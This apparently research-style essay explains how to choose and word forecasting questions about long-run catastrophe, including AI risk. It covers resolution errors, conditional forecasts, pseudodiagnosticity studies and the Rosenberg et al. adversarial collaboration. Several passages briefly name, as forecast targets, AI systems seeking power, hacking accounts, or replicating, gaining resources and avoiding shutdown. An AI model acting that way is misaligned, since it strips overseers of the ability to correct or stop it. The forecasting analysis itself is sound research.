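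McCaslin and colleagues' question about AI shutting people out of institutions resolves Yes if any one of a long list of conditions is met. Some of these concern money, voting, or legal restrictions on housing or jobs. The question also resolves Yes if AI systems restrict the movement of more than 3% of a country's residents for three months, or limit internet access for more than 10% of the population for three months. Each condition has its own size and duration, which helps keep minor incidents from counting. Their question about power-seeking AI also accepts any of several behaviours, such as hacking or taking control of financial accounts, but it requires developers to respond by trying to disable or destroy the system, at a cost of more than five million dollars.

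Joining criteria with AND has the opposite effect in a negative question. The question about whether there will still be no aligned AI with broad human-like abilities by 2070 lists several criteria that a system must meet together. The question resolves Yes if no system meets them all. Each extra criterion therefore makes a Yes more likely and weaker as evidence, even though it seems to make the question stricter.

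### How a few false Yeses weaken a rare question

So far we have assumed that the question resolves correctly. Suppose the question still has a 1% chance of resolving Yes when the rare decisive event has not happened. For instance, a resolver might trust a mistaken report or read a vague rule too broadly.

The event itself happens in 9% of the futures that end in catastrophe and in 0.11% of the others. With the errors included:

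P(Yes|U) = 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.01 = 0.0991

P(Yes|not U) = 0.0011 + 0.9989 × 0.01 = 0.0111

likelihood ratio of a Yes = 0.0991 / 0.0111 = 8.9

The ratio was 81 without errors. A reported Yes now raises P(U) from 10% to about 50% instead of 90%.

In 10,000 possible futures, the event happens in 100. In the other 9,900, a 1% error rate produces 99 false Yeses, so half of all reported Yeses are false. This lowers the question's expected information from 0.026 to 0.015 bits. Making the event more decisive would hardly help. Even if a catastrophe always followed it, the ratio could reach only 9.9. Cutting the rate of false Yeses to 0.1% would help much more, because a Yes would then raise P(U) to 83%.

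The same 1% error rate has little effect on the middling question. A Yes would raise P(U) to 24.3% instead of 25%, because true Yeses greatly outnumber false ones. Rules that prevent a false Yes therefore matter more when the event is rarer.

Missing a real event does much less harm to a rare, smoking-gun question than recording a false one. If the resolver misses one real event in ten, the likelihood ratio of a Yes is still 81, and the forecaster sees a Yes less often. But missed events matter for a hoop test, which asks about a required step, because the valuable answer there is No. If 5% of real events go unrecorded, P(U) after a No is 1.4% instead of 0.44%. Strict resolution rules therefore suit smoking-gun questions, but hoop tests need rules that catch every real case.

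When a human forecaster checked 100 of the AI-resolved questions in Bosse and colleagues' study, one Yes should have been a No, but that sample is too small to establish whether 1% is a realistic rate of false Yeses. The figure probably overstates the danger for an event like a nuclear attack on a capital, since nobody would have to rely on one resolver's reading of the news. False Yeses are a greater worry when the rule depends on judgement, such as whether an AI system "sought power" or a response was "inadequate". For a rare event, a separate check of any reported Yes takes little work. If it caught nine in ten false Yeses and passed all the true ones, it would reduce the rate from 1% to 0.1%.

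### Rules that leave the answer open

Even prediction markets, where money depends on the wording, have plenty of vague rules. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes a Kalshi contract on whether a particular Claude model would be the top-ranked AI model on 30 April 2026. The rule didn't name a leaderboard, and rankings can disagree, so the answer depended partly on which leaderboard the operator chose.

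Naming a source can also change the event. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026) describes two markets on New York's highest temperature that used different weather stations, one in Central Park and the other at LaGuardia Airport. On some days, one market could correctly resolve to yes and the other to no.

Vague rules also make forecasts harder to interpret. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) discusses a contract about Iran whose price fell almost to zero because traders agreed that a rescue operation involving an F-15E fighter did not meet its terms. Those who bet on No knew about the operation but lost because they misjudged how the rule would apply to it. A low P(C) can therefore mean that the forecaster doubts the event will happen, or that she doubts it will meet the contract's terms.

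Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, studied disputes on Polymarket, another prediction market. Of the 529,408 contracts with a usable record, 0.31% had their resolution formally challenged. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of a dispute were about five times as high for contracts with no identifiable source as for those that used an automatic data feed. The odds were also 23% higher for each extra school grade of reading difficulty. These are correlations, and a challenge doesn't prove that a ruling was wrong. The low dispute rate doesn't prove that the other 99.7% of rulings were right either, since most contracts attracted little money and perhaps little scrutiny.

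Some questions have clear rules but no obtainable answer. Dai and colleagues examined 50 questions that their AI resolver couldn't settle. Half needed data that was missing, inaccessible or not detailed enough. Another 32% concerned things that nobody reliably records, especially when they don't happen. For instance, two covers are enough to show that at least two women appeared on the cover of *TIME*, but showing that this didn't happen requires checking every issue. In the remaining 18%, the event or the data fell outside the window.

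### What automated question writing can do

Bosse and colleagues have automated most of this checking. Their system started with 2,500 pieces of text, mainly news articles and analyses of large companies. AI agents with web access turned these into 14,073 rough questions, and other agents added definitions, dates and sources. Three agents then rated whether each question was worth forecasting, whether it was unambiguous, and whether an AI could resolve it. A question needed the top rating on all three. Another agent made a trial forecast to identify trivial questions. After removing duplicates, the system kept 1,499 questions, about one in nine of the rough ones.

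Three AI agents then resolved each question, with a fourth to settle disagreements. In the hand-checked sample of 100, they made one false Yes, one false No and failed to cancel two questions that they should have cancelled. Three questions in the sample needed cancelling. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate a cancellation rate of about 4%, with an uncertainty range of 1.1% to 8.4%, which includes Metaculus's historical rate of about 8%. Outside forecasters reviewed 149 of the questions. They accepted 75%, dismissed 17% as trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

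The system is evidently good at producing clear questions, but it doesn't select them for what they show about a long-run outcome. Its instructions specify "high entropy", meaning the answer should be uncertain. A reasonable forecast should lie between 5% and 95%, ideally between 30% and 70%, and two good forecasters should be able to differ by 20 percentage points. These requirements are sensible for the system's purpose, which is to compare forecasters.

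The uncertainty of an indicator's answer sets only an upper limit on how informative the indicator can be. A coin toss has a full bit of entropy but provides no information about any catastrophe. The common weak question is as uncertain as a coin toss, yet it scores far below the middling question, whose P(C) of 20% is outside the ideal range. The rare decisive question would fall below even the 5% minimum.

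In a second experiment, more relevant to choosing indicators, Bosse and colleagues had an agent write three to five subquestions for each of 500 questions, meant to be informative about the main one. Forecasts made with the extra research and subforecasts had an average Brier score of 0.132, compared with 0.141 without them. The improvement is encouraging, but the subquestions also brought more research, some of it done two days later, so the gain may not come from good question choice. Anyone adapting the system to long-run risk should also have forecasters or AI models estimate P(U), P(C) and P(U|C) and discard questions with little expected information.

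### A checklist for wording

Before sending a question to forecasters, the writer should be able to answer these:

- Would every event that counts as a Yes move P(U) in the same direction?
- Is there an earlier public sign that would make the answer old news?
- What is the current value, and would a higher or lower threshold score better?
- Could the event happen by the deadline whatever is coming, or too late for the source to report it?
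- Does each item on an OR list deserve its place, and is each AND condition worth the Yeses it removes?
- Which named source settles the answer, and what happens if it disappears or the event is postponed?
- How could the question resolve Yes without the event, and how does that chance compare with P(C)?
- If a No is the valuable answer, would anyone notice an event that should have made it a Yes?

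## How to get usable conditional forecasts

Scoring even a well-worded question requires probabilities, and people find conditional forecasts harder to give than ordinary ones. A forecaster has to imagine that an event has happened, work out what else would probably be true, and estimate the long-run risk in that case.

### Which numbers to ask for

An interviewer needs P(U), P(C) and P(U|C), and can derive P(U|not C) from them. Before deriving anything, she should apply a coherence test, which is the earlier limit on how alarming an event can be:

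P(U) ≥ P(C) × P(U|C)

For example, if P(U) is 0.25% and P(C) is 5%, then P(U|C) cannot exceed 0.0025/0.05, or 5%. A forecaster who says 8% is implying a 0.4% chance that both C and U happen, which is more than her 0.25% for U, and the formula for P(U|not C) gives a negative probability. The interviewer can check this in her head, since P(U|C) can be at most 20 times P(U) when P(C) is 5%.

Numbers can pass the test and still be implausible. If the forecaster says 4.9% instead of 8%, the derived P(U|not C) is about 0.005%, or 1 in 19,000. This implies that a No would make the catastrophe almost 50 times less likely, which she probably doesn't believe. The interviewer should therefore read the derived number back to her and let her revise her answer.

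Asking for P(U|not C) separately also tests whether a forecaster's numbers are consistent. Suppose she gives the middling question its usual numbers (P(U) = 10%, P(C) = 20% and P(U|C) = 25%) but says that a No would leave the risk at 8%. Her two conditional forecasts then imply a P(U) of 11.4%, not 10%. Deriving P(U|not C) from her other three numbers would have given 6.25% and hidden the inconsistency.

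Deriving the fourth number can also magnify a mistake. If C has an 80% chance and is irrelevant to U, which has a 10% chance, a forecaster who says 12% for P(U|C) is wrong by two points, but the derived P(U|not C) is 2%, which is wrong by eight. Asking for the forecast conditional on the less probable answer and deriving the other is safer. Here, a two-point error in P(U|not C) would change P(U|C) by half a point.

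*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* adds the rule that an indicator must not share its resolution criteria with U. A yes to "U happens, and so does something else" would make U certain, so the question could score very well, but nobody would learn the answer before learning whether U happened.

### Asking for likelihoods instead

The interviewer could ask for P(C|U) and P(C|not U) directly. Any two likelihoods are consistent with any prior, so this format cannot produce impossible numbers. Two people with very different priors can also compare their likelihoods without converting them. And people tend to update less than Bayes' rule requires when they combine evidence in their heads, which is a reason to have them judge the evidence and let a computer combine it.

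Still, few people find it easy to reason backwards from 2100. A reasonable compromise is to ask for conditional forecasts and then read P(C|U) back to the forecaster as a share: "So this event happens in 98% of the futures that end in catastrophe?" The forecaster who said 4.9% was implying that share. A forecast fails the coherence test exactly when this share exceeds 100%. Neither format has a track record on questions about 2100, because none of those questions has resolved.

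### How people choose evidence

An interviewer who asks for likelihoods should ask how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis, because people often attend to only one. *The influence of feedback and diagnostic data on pseudodiagnosticity* (Doherty, Schiavo and colleagues, 1981) describes an experiment the researchers ran in 1979. Participants had two hypotheses and two pieces of data, which gave four likelihoods, and could look at any two. A likelihood ratio requires both likelihoods for the same piece of data, but the overwhelming majority of participants chose another pair and drew conclusions from it. The researchers named this tendency *pseudodiagnosticity*.

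For the 1981 experiment, 167 students imagined finding a pot with a wide mouth and a curved handle on a dive. It was equally likely to have come from either of two islands. Stickers covered these four figures:

| Share of pots with the feature | Coral Island | Shell Island |
|---|---|---|
| Wide mouth | 61% | 66% |
| Curved handle | 52% | 58% |

Both features are more common on Shell, and if they are independent, the chance that the pot came from Coral is 45%. But a student who uncovers only the two Coral figures sees that most Coral pots resemble hers, and may decide that hers is from Coral.

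Each student did four such problems and learned the right answer after each. In the control group, 20% chose a useful pair on the first problem and 33% on the last. The other group had to uncover a third figure each time, so they always saw one complete pair, and the share who chose a useful pair rose from 26% to 71%. In the control group, 41 students chose a useless pair on the third problem but still named the right island by luck, and all of them chose a useless pair again on the fourth.

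Professional training doesn't seem to prevent the mistake. *On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data* (Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues, 1996) describes an earlier study of 65 advanced medical students. The students knew that 84% of patients with one disease had a rash, and could ask for one more figure to help them choose between two diseases. Only 11 asked on both of their problems for the rate of rashes in the other disease. If the students had chosen at random, about seven would have done so.

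The same article describes a 1986 experiment by Skov and Sherman with a much better result. Participants had to decide whether a creature on the planet Vuma was a glom or a fizo, a scenario that Nelson later reused. They were shown how common each of twelve features was in both species, and chose two to ask about. For example, 10% of gloms and 50% of fizos wore hula hoops, while 28% of gloms and 32% of fizos ate iron ore. Participants strongly preferred features like hula hoops, which separate the species well.

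Doherty and colleagues attribute the difference to the information people are given. People can tell which question is better when they see both likelihoods, but when one is missing, they often fail to look for it. As evidence, they cite an experiment that randomly assigned people to the two kinds of task, with the same creatures in both. People chose well in one task and badly in the other.

Crupi, Tentori and Lombardi (2009), in *Pseudodiagnosticity Revisited*, dispute that the bad choices were mistakes, arguing that they mostly fit the best strategy for someone who wants to name the right hypothesis. A calculation with invented assumptions shows how that could be. Suppose a doctor knows the 84% figure, treats each missing figure as equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, and assumes that the two symptoms are independent. If she picks the first disease, she has a 63% chance of being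 right. Learning how common the rash is in the second disease raises this only to 64%, because only a figure above 84% would change her choice. Learning how common the other symptom is in the first disease raises it to 68%. If she starts with 35% instead of 84%, the rash rate in the second disease becomes the better choice, and most people who started with 35% chose it in an experiment that Crupi and colleagues cite.

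The argument makes it harder to call people irrational, but it doesn't settle how they generally behave. *Illusory Diagnosticity and Preference Hierarchy Under Numerically Opaque Stimulus Conditions* (Anderson and Doherty, 2023) reports three studies designed to avoid these disputes. People again tended to seek non-diagnostic information, although some individuals consistently preferred diagnostic information. This is only a short conference abstract, but the remedy takes just one extra question, so question writers needn't wait for the debate to end. Whenever a forecaster says how likely a warning sign would be before a catastrophe, the interviewer should also ask how likely it would be if no catastrophe were coming.

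### Don't ask forecasters how useful a question is

*Experience matters* (Nelson, McKenzie and colleagues, 2010) found that people often don't choose questions by expected information, and that their preferences depend on how they learned the probabilities. Having forecasters rate each question's usefulness would save time, but their ratings may not reflect expected information.

Students classified simulated plankton into two species, and got feedback on every specimen until they had mastered the probabilities. The median student needed between 690 and 1,082 specimens, depending on the condition. The researchers then hid the features and let each student view one per specimen. In one condition, 70% of the plankton belonged to species A, and the two features were as follows:

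- The first feature appeared in 24% of species B and never in A. Seeing it identifies a B, so viewing this feature raises the chance of a correct guess from 70% to 77%.
- The second feature appeared in 57% of species A and never in B. Seeing it proves that the specimen is an A, but a student would have guessed A anyway. If it is absent, A is still very slightly the better guess, so accuracy stays at 70%.

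The second feature has about twice as much expected information (0.28 bits versus 0.135 bits), but 82% of the students preferred the first. Across the four conditions, 82% to 97% of students preferred the feature that most improved their guesses. When students read the same probabilities as percentages in a questionnaire, only 27% to 65% preferred that feature, and a student's choices in one format did not predict those in the other.

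Forecasters can't practise on a thousand catastrophes, so they are more like the people who answered the questionnaire, whose preferences were much less consistent. If they judge a question by whether an answer would change their best guess, they will undervalue most indicators of an improbable risk. Of our four example questions, only the rare decisive one would have any value by that standard, as it would for a decision with a 50% threshold. So forecasters should supply the probabilities and leave a formula to score the questions.

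People may also need help interpreting the answers. *Information selection and use in hypothesis testing* (Slowiaczek, Klayman and colleagues, 1992) found that people who choose questions well can still draw poor conclusions from the answers.

### Very small probabilities

For many forecasters, P(U) is well below 1%. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023), written with the Forecasting Research Institute after its tournament on existential risks, describes two opposite errors. People usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but they give it too much weight once someone asks them to think about it. In an interview about conditional forecasts, people spend up to an hour imagining disasters, so giving them too much weight seems the greater danger.

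Morris proposes giving forecasters a familiar risk for comparison, such as being struck by lightning, and asking whether the risk in question is higher or lower. Stan Pinsent, a commenter on the post, suggested asking for probabilities as "1 in x" instead of percentages, and settling the order of magnitude (between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, say) before narrowing it down. He also suspected that people say 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% far more often than the reverse, because they rarely think about such improbable events. The post gives no results for these proposals.

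Forecasters may also be answering an easier question than the one they were asked. Another reader, Vasco Grilo, pointed out that the world's population would have to shrink by 99.99994% to reach 5,000, and guessed that many people were picturing losses of 99% to 99.99%. Asking about several levels of loss would make forecasters separate these cases.

Money is a poor incentive for accurate forecasts of global catastrophes. Lehmann (2025) explains in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that an expert can't enjoy a reward after a catastrophe, so she cares only about looking accurate if it doesn't happen, in which case a forecast of zero looks best. One alternative is to score each forecaster against a combination of other people's forecasts. Lehmann reports that in an experiment by Atanasov and colleagues on low-probability events, this made forecasts significantly more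 accurate than offering no incentive, and did about as well as Brier scoring. But he reviews more than 25 ways of rewarding answers that nobody can verify, and finds the evidence for them generally weak.

### Random error makes useless questions look informative

Expected information can't be negative, so mistakes don't cancel out when a question is worthless. Take a question with P(C) at 50% that has nothing to do with a 10% risk. Both conditional forecasts should be 10%. If the forecaster says 12% for a Yes, the derived forecast for a No is 8%, and the question appears to be worth

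0.469 − (0.5 × 0.529 + 0.5 × 0.402) = 0.0032 bits

That is 0.69% of the maximum, about four times the score of the common weak question, which is at least slightly relevant. The score would be the same if she had said 8% for a Yes and 12% for a No.

Picking the best questions from a long list makes this worse. Suppose all 75 questions on a list are like this one, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of two points. The largest error will typically be about five points, giving that question a score of around 4.5%. These figures come from invented forecasts, but they suggest some caution about real scores. If a forecaster with a P(U) of 0.25% gave conditional forecasts of 0.3% and 0.2% for an irrelevant question, it would score 0.29% of the maximum, as much as the best website question in the conditional trees study. Errors that small could not explain that study's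 top averages of 6.3% and 3.6%.

Forecasters sometimes recognise that a question is irrelevant and leave their estimate unchanged. For example, the website questions about chess and films scored 0.00%. The inflation is probably worst for questions that sound relevant.

There are several remedies:

- **Ask again.** The same people can repeat their forecasts a few weeks later without seeing their earlier answers. If the errors are independent, averaging the two rounds halves the spurious score. People who remember what they said will repeat their errors, so the real gain will be smaller.
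- **Average forecasts before scoring.** Averaging eight people's *scores* leaves the inflation in place. If we average their conditional forecasts first, errors in opposite directions cancel, and the 0.69% falls to about 0.09%.
- **Include irrelevant control questions.** Their average score estimates how much of every other score is error. They should resemble the real questions in subject and P(C), because forecasters would see through one about the World Series and correctly give it zero.

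### Evidence is not the same as effect

P(U|C) is the probability of U for someone who learns that C has happened. It doesn't tell us what would follow if somebody made C happen. Return to the climate question, and suppose that C is whether governments build extensive sea walls by 2040. These invented figures describe 1,000 possible futures:

| Sea level | Walls built? | Futures | Catastrophes | Risk |
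|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises fast | Yes | 160 | 48 | 30% |
| Rises fast | No | 40 | 14 | 35% |
| Rises slowly | Yes | 80 | 2 | 2.5% |
| Rises slowly | No | 720 | 36 | 5% |

The walls reduce the risk whether the sea rises fast or slowly. But governments build them mostly when the sea is rising fast, so learning that walls were built raises the estimated risk of catastrophe. Of the 240 futures with walls, 50 end in catastrophe, so P(U|C) is 20.8%. P(U|not C) is 50/760, or 6.6%. If governments built walls in every future, the risk would be 0.20 × 30% + 0.80 × 2.5% = 8%. If they never built any, it would be 11%.

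The right number for an indicator question is 20.8%. Someone deciding whether to build walls needs the 8% and the 11%, and would make a serious mistake by using the conditional forecasts instead. Morris recommends asking how likely an outcome is if society follows one policy or another, but this works only if forecasters know which kind of probability to estimate. The interviewer could say "Suppose you read in 2040 that the walls exist" to ask about the walls as evidence, and "Suppose a coin toss had decided whether to build them" to ask about their effect.

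### Conditional pairs and markets

Forecasting platforms can collect conditional forecasts from the public. Metaculus (2023) introduced *conditional pairs*, which link a parent question (here, C) to a child question (U). Forecasters give one probability for the child if the parent resolves Yes and another if it resolves No. In one of the site's examples, they put the chance that Alphabet's market value would fall below $1 trillion at 56% if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached a 5% market share, and at 44% if it didn't. Two people can agree on how likely each event is but disagree about how the two are connected, and their answers to a conditional pair can show that disagreement. Metaculus notes that one event may cause the other or that a third factor may drive both, so the 12-point gap is not an estimate of Bing's effect on Alphabet.

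Only the forecast for the branch that happens can be scored. If Bing misses 5%, nobody finds out whether 56% was a good forecast. This matters little when the parent's probability is close to 50%, but a forecaster who answers 100 unrelated pairs whose parents each have a 1% chance should expect only one of her 100 forecasts conditional on Yes to be scored. Lehmann points out that honest forecasts are still best when scoring is unlikely, because multiplying every expected score by the same small number doesn't change which answer is best. But it does shrink the reward for careful thought by the same factor.

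In a *conditional market*, traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if U happens, and the operator refunds every trade if C doesn't happen. The price should settle near P(U|C), because traders gain or lose money only if C happens.

Conditional markets work badly for rare conditions. Suppose C has a 1% chance of happening within a year, the contract costs 70 cents, and a trader is sure it should cost 90. She gains 20 cents on average if C happens and nothing if it doesn't, so her expected profit is 0.2 cents. If she left the 70 cents in a bank at 4% interest, she would earn 2.8 cents. She has no reason to correct the price, so it can stay wrong all year. A conditional market is therefore poorly suited to the rare decisive question, whose value depends almost entirely on P(U|C). It would be better to pay a few forecasters for their time and ask them to explain their answers.

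### When one respondent decides the average

Because expected information grows roughly with the square of the change in belief, a single large answer can swamp many small ones. Suppose eight forecasters all put P(U) at 1% and P(C) at 10%. Seven say that a Yes would raise the risk to 1.2%, and the eighth says 9%. The eighth forecaster's estimate moves 40 times as far as the others', but her score is more than 800 times theirs (32% of the maximum against 0.04%). There are at least three ways to summarise the group:

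| Method | Percentage of maximum |
|---|---|
| Average the eight scores | 4.0% |
| Average the conditional forecasts, then score | 1.1% |
| Take the median score | 0.04% |

The question rates fairly well under the first method but is worthless under the last. Averaging the forecasts first is a sensible default when the priors are similar, because it reduces random error without discarding the outlier. If the priors differ widely, the pooled P(U) will mostly reflect the views of the most worried people, and individual percentages are easier to interpret.

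Someone should ask the eighth forecaster for her reasoning, because no formula can determine whether she misread the question or knows something that the others don't. If she has a good reason, the other seven should hear it and forecast again, and if she made a mistake, such as misplacing a decimal point, she can correct it. Whoever publishes the result should show all eight answers, as Metaculus began to do for conditional pairs in March 2023 by adding histograms of the forecasts on each branch.

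## How to choose a set of questions for a dispute or a decision

The questions with the best individual scores don't always make the best set, because two of them may provide the same evidence. A question may also be informative to only one side of a dispute, or its answer may not change anyone's plans.

### Overlapping evidence

Suppose two questions each have the middling question's likelihoods, and both resolve Yes. Each Yes has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the questions are independent given U, the ratios multiply, and the odds of catastrophe become 1/9 × 3 × 3 = 1, or a probability of 50%. But if the two questions describe the same event in different words, the second Yes adds no information, and the probability stays at 25%, where the first Yes put it.

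Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. The general rule is

odds of U after both = odds of U before × P(C1|U) / P(C1|not U) × P(C2|U and C1) / P(C2|not U and C1)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio of the second Yes for someone who already knows about the first. Suppose that once the first event has happened, the second happens in 80% of the futures that end in catastrophe and in 60% of the others. The second Yes then has a ratio of 1.33 instead of 3 and raises P(U) from 25% to 30.8%.

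Overlap between questions causes larger errors as the list grows. A forecaster who starts at 10% and multiplies in ten likelihood ratios of 3 reaches odds of 6,561 to 1 in favour of catastrophe. If all ten questions resolved Yes because of one event, her probability should be only 25%, the same as after a single Yes.

### Choosing each question by what it adds

A question writer can start with the most informative question, then repeatedly add whichever candidate most increases the expected information of the whole set. The required step is the most informative of our four questions, so it goes first. The table shows three candidates for second place, including a reworded copy of the required step. We assume that the middling question and the rare decisive question are independent of the required step given U.

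| Second question | Percentage of maximum alone | Percentage of maximum with the required step |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the required step | 16.9% | 16.9% |
| Middling | 7.9% | 23.9% |
| Rare decisive | 5.5% | 21.3% |

The copy has the best individual score and adds nothing. The middling question adds 7.1 percentage points, slightly less than it would provide alone.

Adding one question at a time can miss questions that are informative only together. For example, suppose two rival countries each have a 50% chance of acquiring a new weapon, independently of each other. The risk of catastrophe is 20% if exactly one of them gets it, and zero if both do or neither does. Learning whether one country gets the weapon leaves the risk at 10%, so each question scores zero alone. The pair scores 23% of the maximum. A writer who suspects that two events matter mainly in combination should score them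 as a pair before discarding either.

The probabilities needed to evaluate a set of questions are hard to get. Four Yes/No questions have sixteen possible combinations of answers. To treat each combination separately, a forecaster must supply sixteen conditional forecasts of U and fifteen probabilities for the combinations themselves. If the questions are independent given U, the forecaster needs only nine numbers: the prior for U and two likelihoods for each question.

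Asking each forecaster for sixteen conditional forecasts is rarely practical. A quicker check is to take the two questions most likely to overlap and ask the forecaster how much a Yes to the second would change her estimate if the first had already resolved Yes. If she says very little, the writer can drop one of them.

### When can a question bring two people closer?

People who disagree about a risk often look for a question whose answer would settle the matter. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), score questions for this purpose by their *value of discrimination* (VOD):

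VOD = disagreement now − [P(C) × disagreement after a Yes + P(not C) × disagreement after a No]

Two forecasters should expect to disagree less once the question resolves if its VOD is positive, and more if it is negative.

The simplest measure of disagreement is the gap between their forecasts in percentage points. Suppose forecaster A puts the risk at a, and would move to a1 after a Yes or a0 after a No. Forecaster B's numbers are b, b1 and b0. A is more worried than B whatever the answer, and they agree on P(C). Then:

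expected gap = P(C) × (a1 − b1) + P(not C) × (a0 − b0)

= [P(C) × a1 + P(not C) × a0] − [P(C) × b1 + P(not C) × b0]

= a − b

The last step holds because each person's average posterior equals her prior. The expected gap therefore equals the present gap, however informative the question is, unless one of the answers would make B the more worried of the two. In that case, the expected gap is larger. So two people who agree on the probability of an event can't expect its resolution to bring them closer, although one of the two answers may.

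Rosenberg and colleagues asked about an event like this, a theoretical solution to AI alignment that most people who had thought carefully about it would accept. People worried about AI and sceptics both gave it a median forecast of 5%. A Yes would cut the worried group's median risk estimate from 25% to 2%, close to the sceptics' 0.1%. But a No is nineteen times as likely as a Yes, and after a No someone with the worried group's median figures must raise their estimate to 26.2%. The expected gap between the groups therefore remains 24.9 points.

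### A case where the gap shrinks

The expected gap can shrink if the two people disagree about P(C):

| | P(U) now | P(C) | P(U) after Yes | P(U) after No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 35% | 10% |
| B | 1% | 5% | 10% | 0.53% |
| Gap | 19 points | | 25 points | 9.5 points |

To weight the two gaps, we need a single P(C). Rosenberg and colleagues use the geometric mean of the two people's odds. Here that is √(0.667 × 0.0526) = 0.187, a probability of 15.8%. The expected gap is then 0.158 × 25 + 0.842 × 9.5, or about 12 points, down from 19.

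Both forecasters would expect some convergence even if each used her own P(C). A would expect B's forecast to end up at 4.3% on average, and B would expect A's to fall to 11.3%. Each would expect her own forecast to stay the same on average, so they can't both be right about whose forecast will move.

The ideal dispute for this method would be one in which the two sides disagree only about whether an event will happen. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused extremely fast economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it didn't. Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%, so learning whether it happens would remove 99.3% of their disagreement. A question writer can therefore search quickly by first asking both sides for P(C), the probability of each candidate event, and keeping the events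 on which their answers differ widely.

### Measuring disagreement in bits

A gap in percentage points treats 0.1% and 1% as nearly the same forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues instead measure disagreement by divergence, adding what A would expect to gain by switching to B's forecast if B were right to what B would expect to gain by switching to A's if A were right. The sum is

disagreement = (a − b) × log2(odds of a / odds of b)

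The disagreement between A and B is 0.88 bits now, and would be 0.57 after a Yes and 0.42 after a No. Its expected value after the answer is 0.44 bits, a reduction of 50%, compared with 37% when the disagreement is measured in percentage points. A Yes would widen the gap from 19 to 25 percentage points but reduce the disagreement in bits, because A's forecast would go from 20 times B's to 3.5 times.

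If two people use the same P(C), learning the answer to C can't reduce their expected disagreement, even when it is measured in bits. Their present forecasts are averages of their forecasts given each answer, weighted by P(C), and averaging two pairs of forecasts with the same weights never increases the divergence between them.

Two people can also converge on a wrong answer. Someone choosing questions for a dispute should first check that each question has some expected information for at least one side, then use VOD to choose among the questions that do.

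### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

Rosenberg and colleagues applied these scores in an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. The eleven members of the concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field, and the organisers expected them to put that chance above 10%.

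The ultimate question was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse in which the world's population stays below one million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

Participants debated in an online forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other side. On the calls they summarised each other's views and then looked for questions whose answers would change those views. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for questions. Every two weeks the organisers turned about eleven of these into questions for ten-minute forecasts, making 33 in all. Four questions also got forecasts that took about an hour each.

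The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, but the two groups' views barely converged. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three cited the response to AI from governments and the public as a reason.

These are some of the more informative questions, all due to resolve by 2030. The first two columns of figures give the median percentage of maximum in each group. The last column gives the share of disagreement that the answer should remove for the median of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

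| Question | Concerned | Sceptics | Disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% | 5.35% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 2.43% | 0.00% | −10.33% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 2.04% | 0.00% | 2.11% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% | 0.57% |
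| Top superforecasters expect technology that could cause extinction by 2100 | 0.00% | 0.45% | 0.00% |

For each group, the best question is whether people who already think like them will change their minds. This question scores well because it summarises a lot of other evidence, but that also means it would overlap with almost any other question in a set. It also doesn't identify what that evidence would be. The question about alignment researchers increases expected disagreement the most, because the sceptics wouldn't react to either answer, while the concerned group would probably see a No and become more worried.

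Several popular topics had no informational value for the median person in either group. They included whether American economic growth will average 4% a year, whether AI will become a partisan issue, and whether the government will require tests before companies deploy AI systems.

### How much the METR question would settle

The METR question was the best way to reduce disagreement for 49 of the 121 pairs. The organisers had asked it twice with slightly different wording, once for a quick forecast and once for a careful one. The two versions ranked first and second by the share of disagreement removed, so anyone who took the top two questions would have chosen the same question twice.

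In the median pair, a sceptic starts at 0.20% and a concerned participant at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. The sceptic gives the event a 15% chance and the concerned participant gives it 31.5%, which combine to 22.2%. A Yes would widen the gap to 30.3 points, because the concerned participant would rise to 30.5% while the sceptic would reach only 0.22%. The two would converge only if the event did not happen, which would reassure the concerned participant and narrow the gap to 19.2 points.

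Rosenberg and colleagues put the expected gap at 21.48 points, a fall of 5.35%. The percentage is correct for disagreement measured by divergence, but they seem to have applied it to the gap in points. Weighting the two gaps directly gives 21.7 points, a fall of 4.6%. Either way, the question is expected to narrow a gap of nearly 23 points by about one point.

The question would be much more useful to other pairs. It would remove 23% of the disagreement between one concerned participant, who gave the event a 55% chance, and one sceptic, who gave it 1%. For many pairs it would make no difference, and a few would expect to disagree more. A Yes would reassure some concerned participants, because it would mean that evaluators had caught the danger in time.

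People can also disagree about the direction of an update. Ten of the 22 participants said that a year of economic growth above 15% before 2070 would make catastrophe more likely, eight said it would make it less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some took such growth as a sign that people can control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI is coming.

### Why the gap stayed open

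Rosenberg and colleagues consider four explanations, one of which is that the groups didn't understand each other. They find moderate evidence against this, because each side could summarise the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did.

A second possible reason is that the groups expect different things to happen by 2030. But they mostly still disagree when they assume that a particular event has happened, which suggests this isn't the main reason. Their medians are 25% and 1% if the METR question resolves Yes, and 40% and 0.2% if there is a war between major powers.

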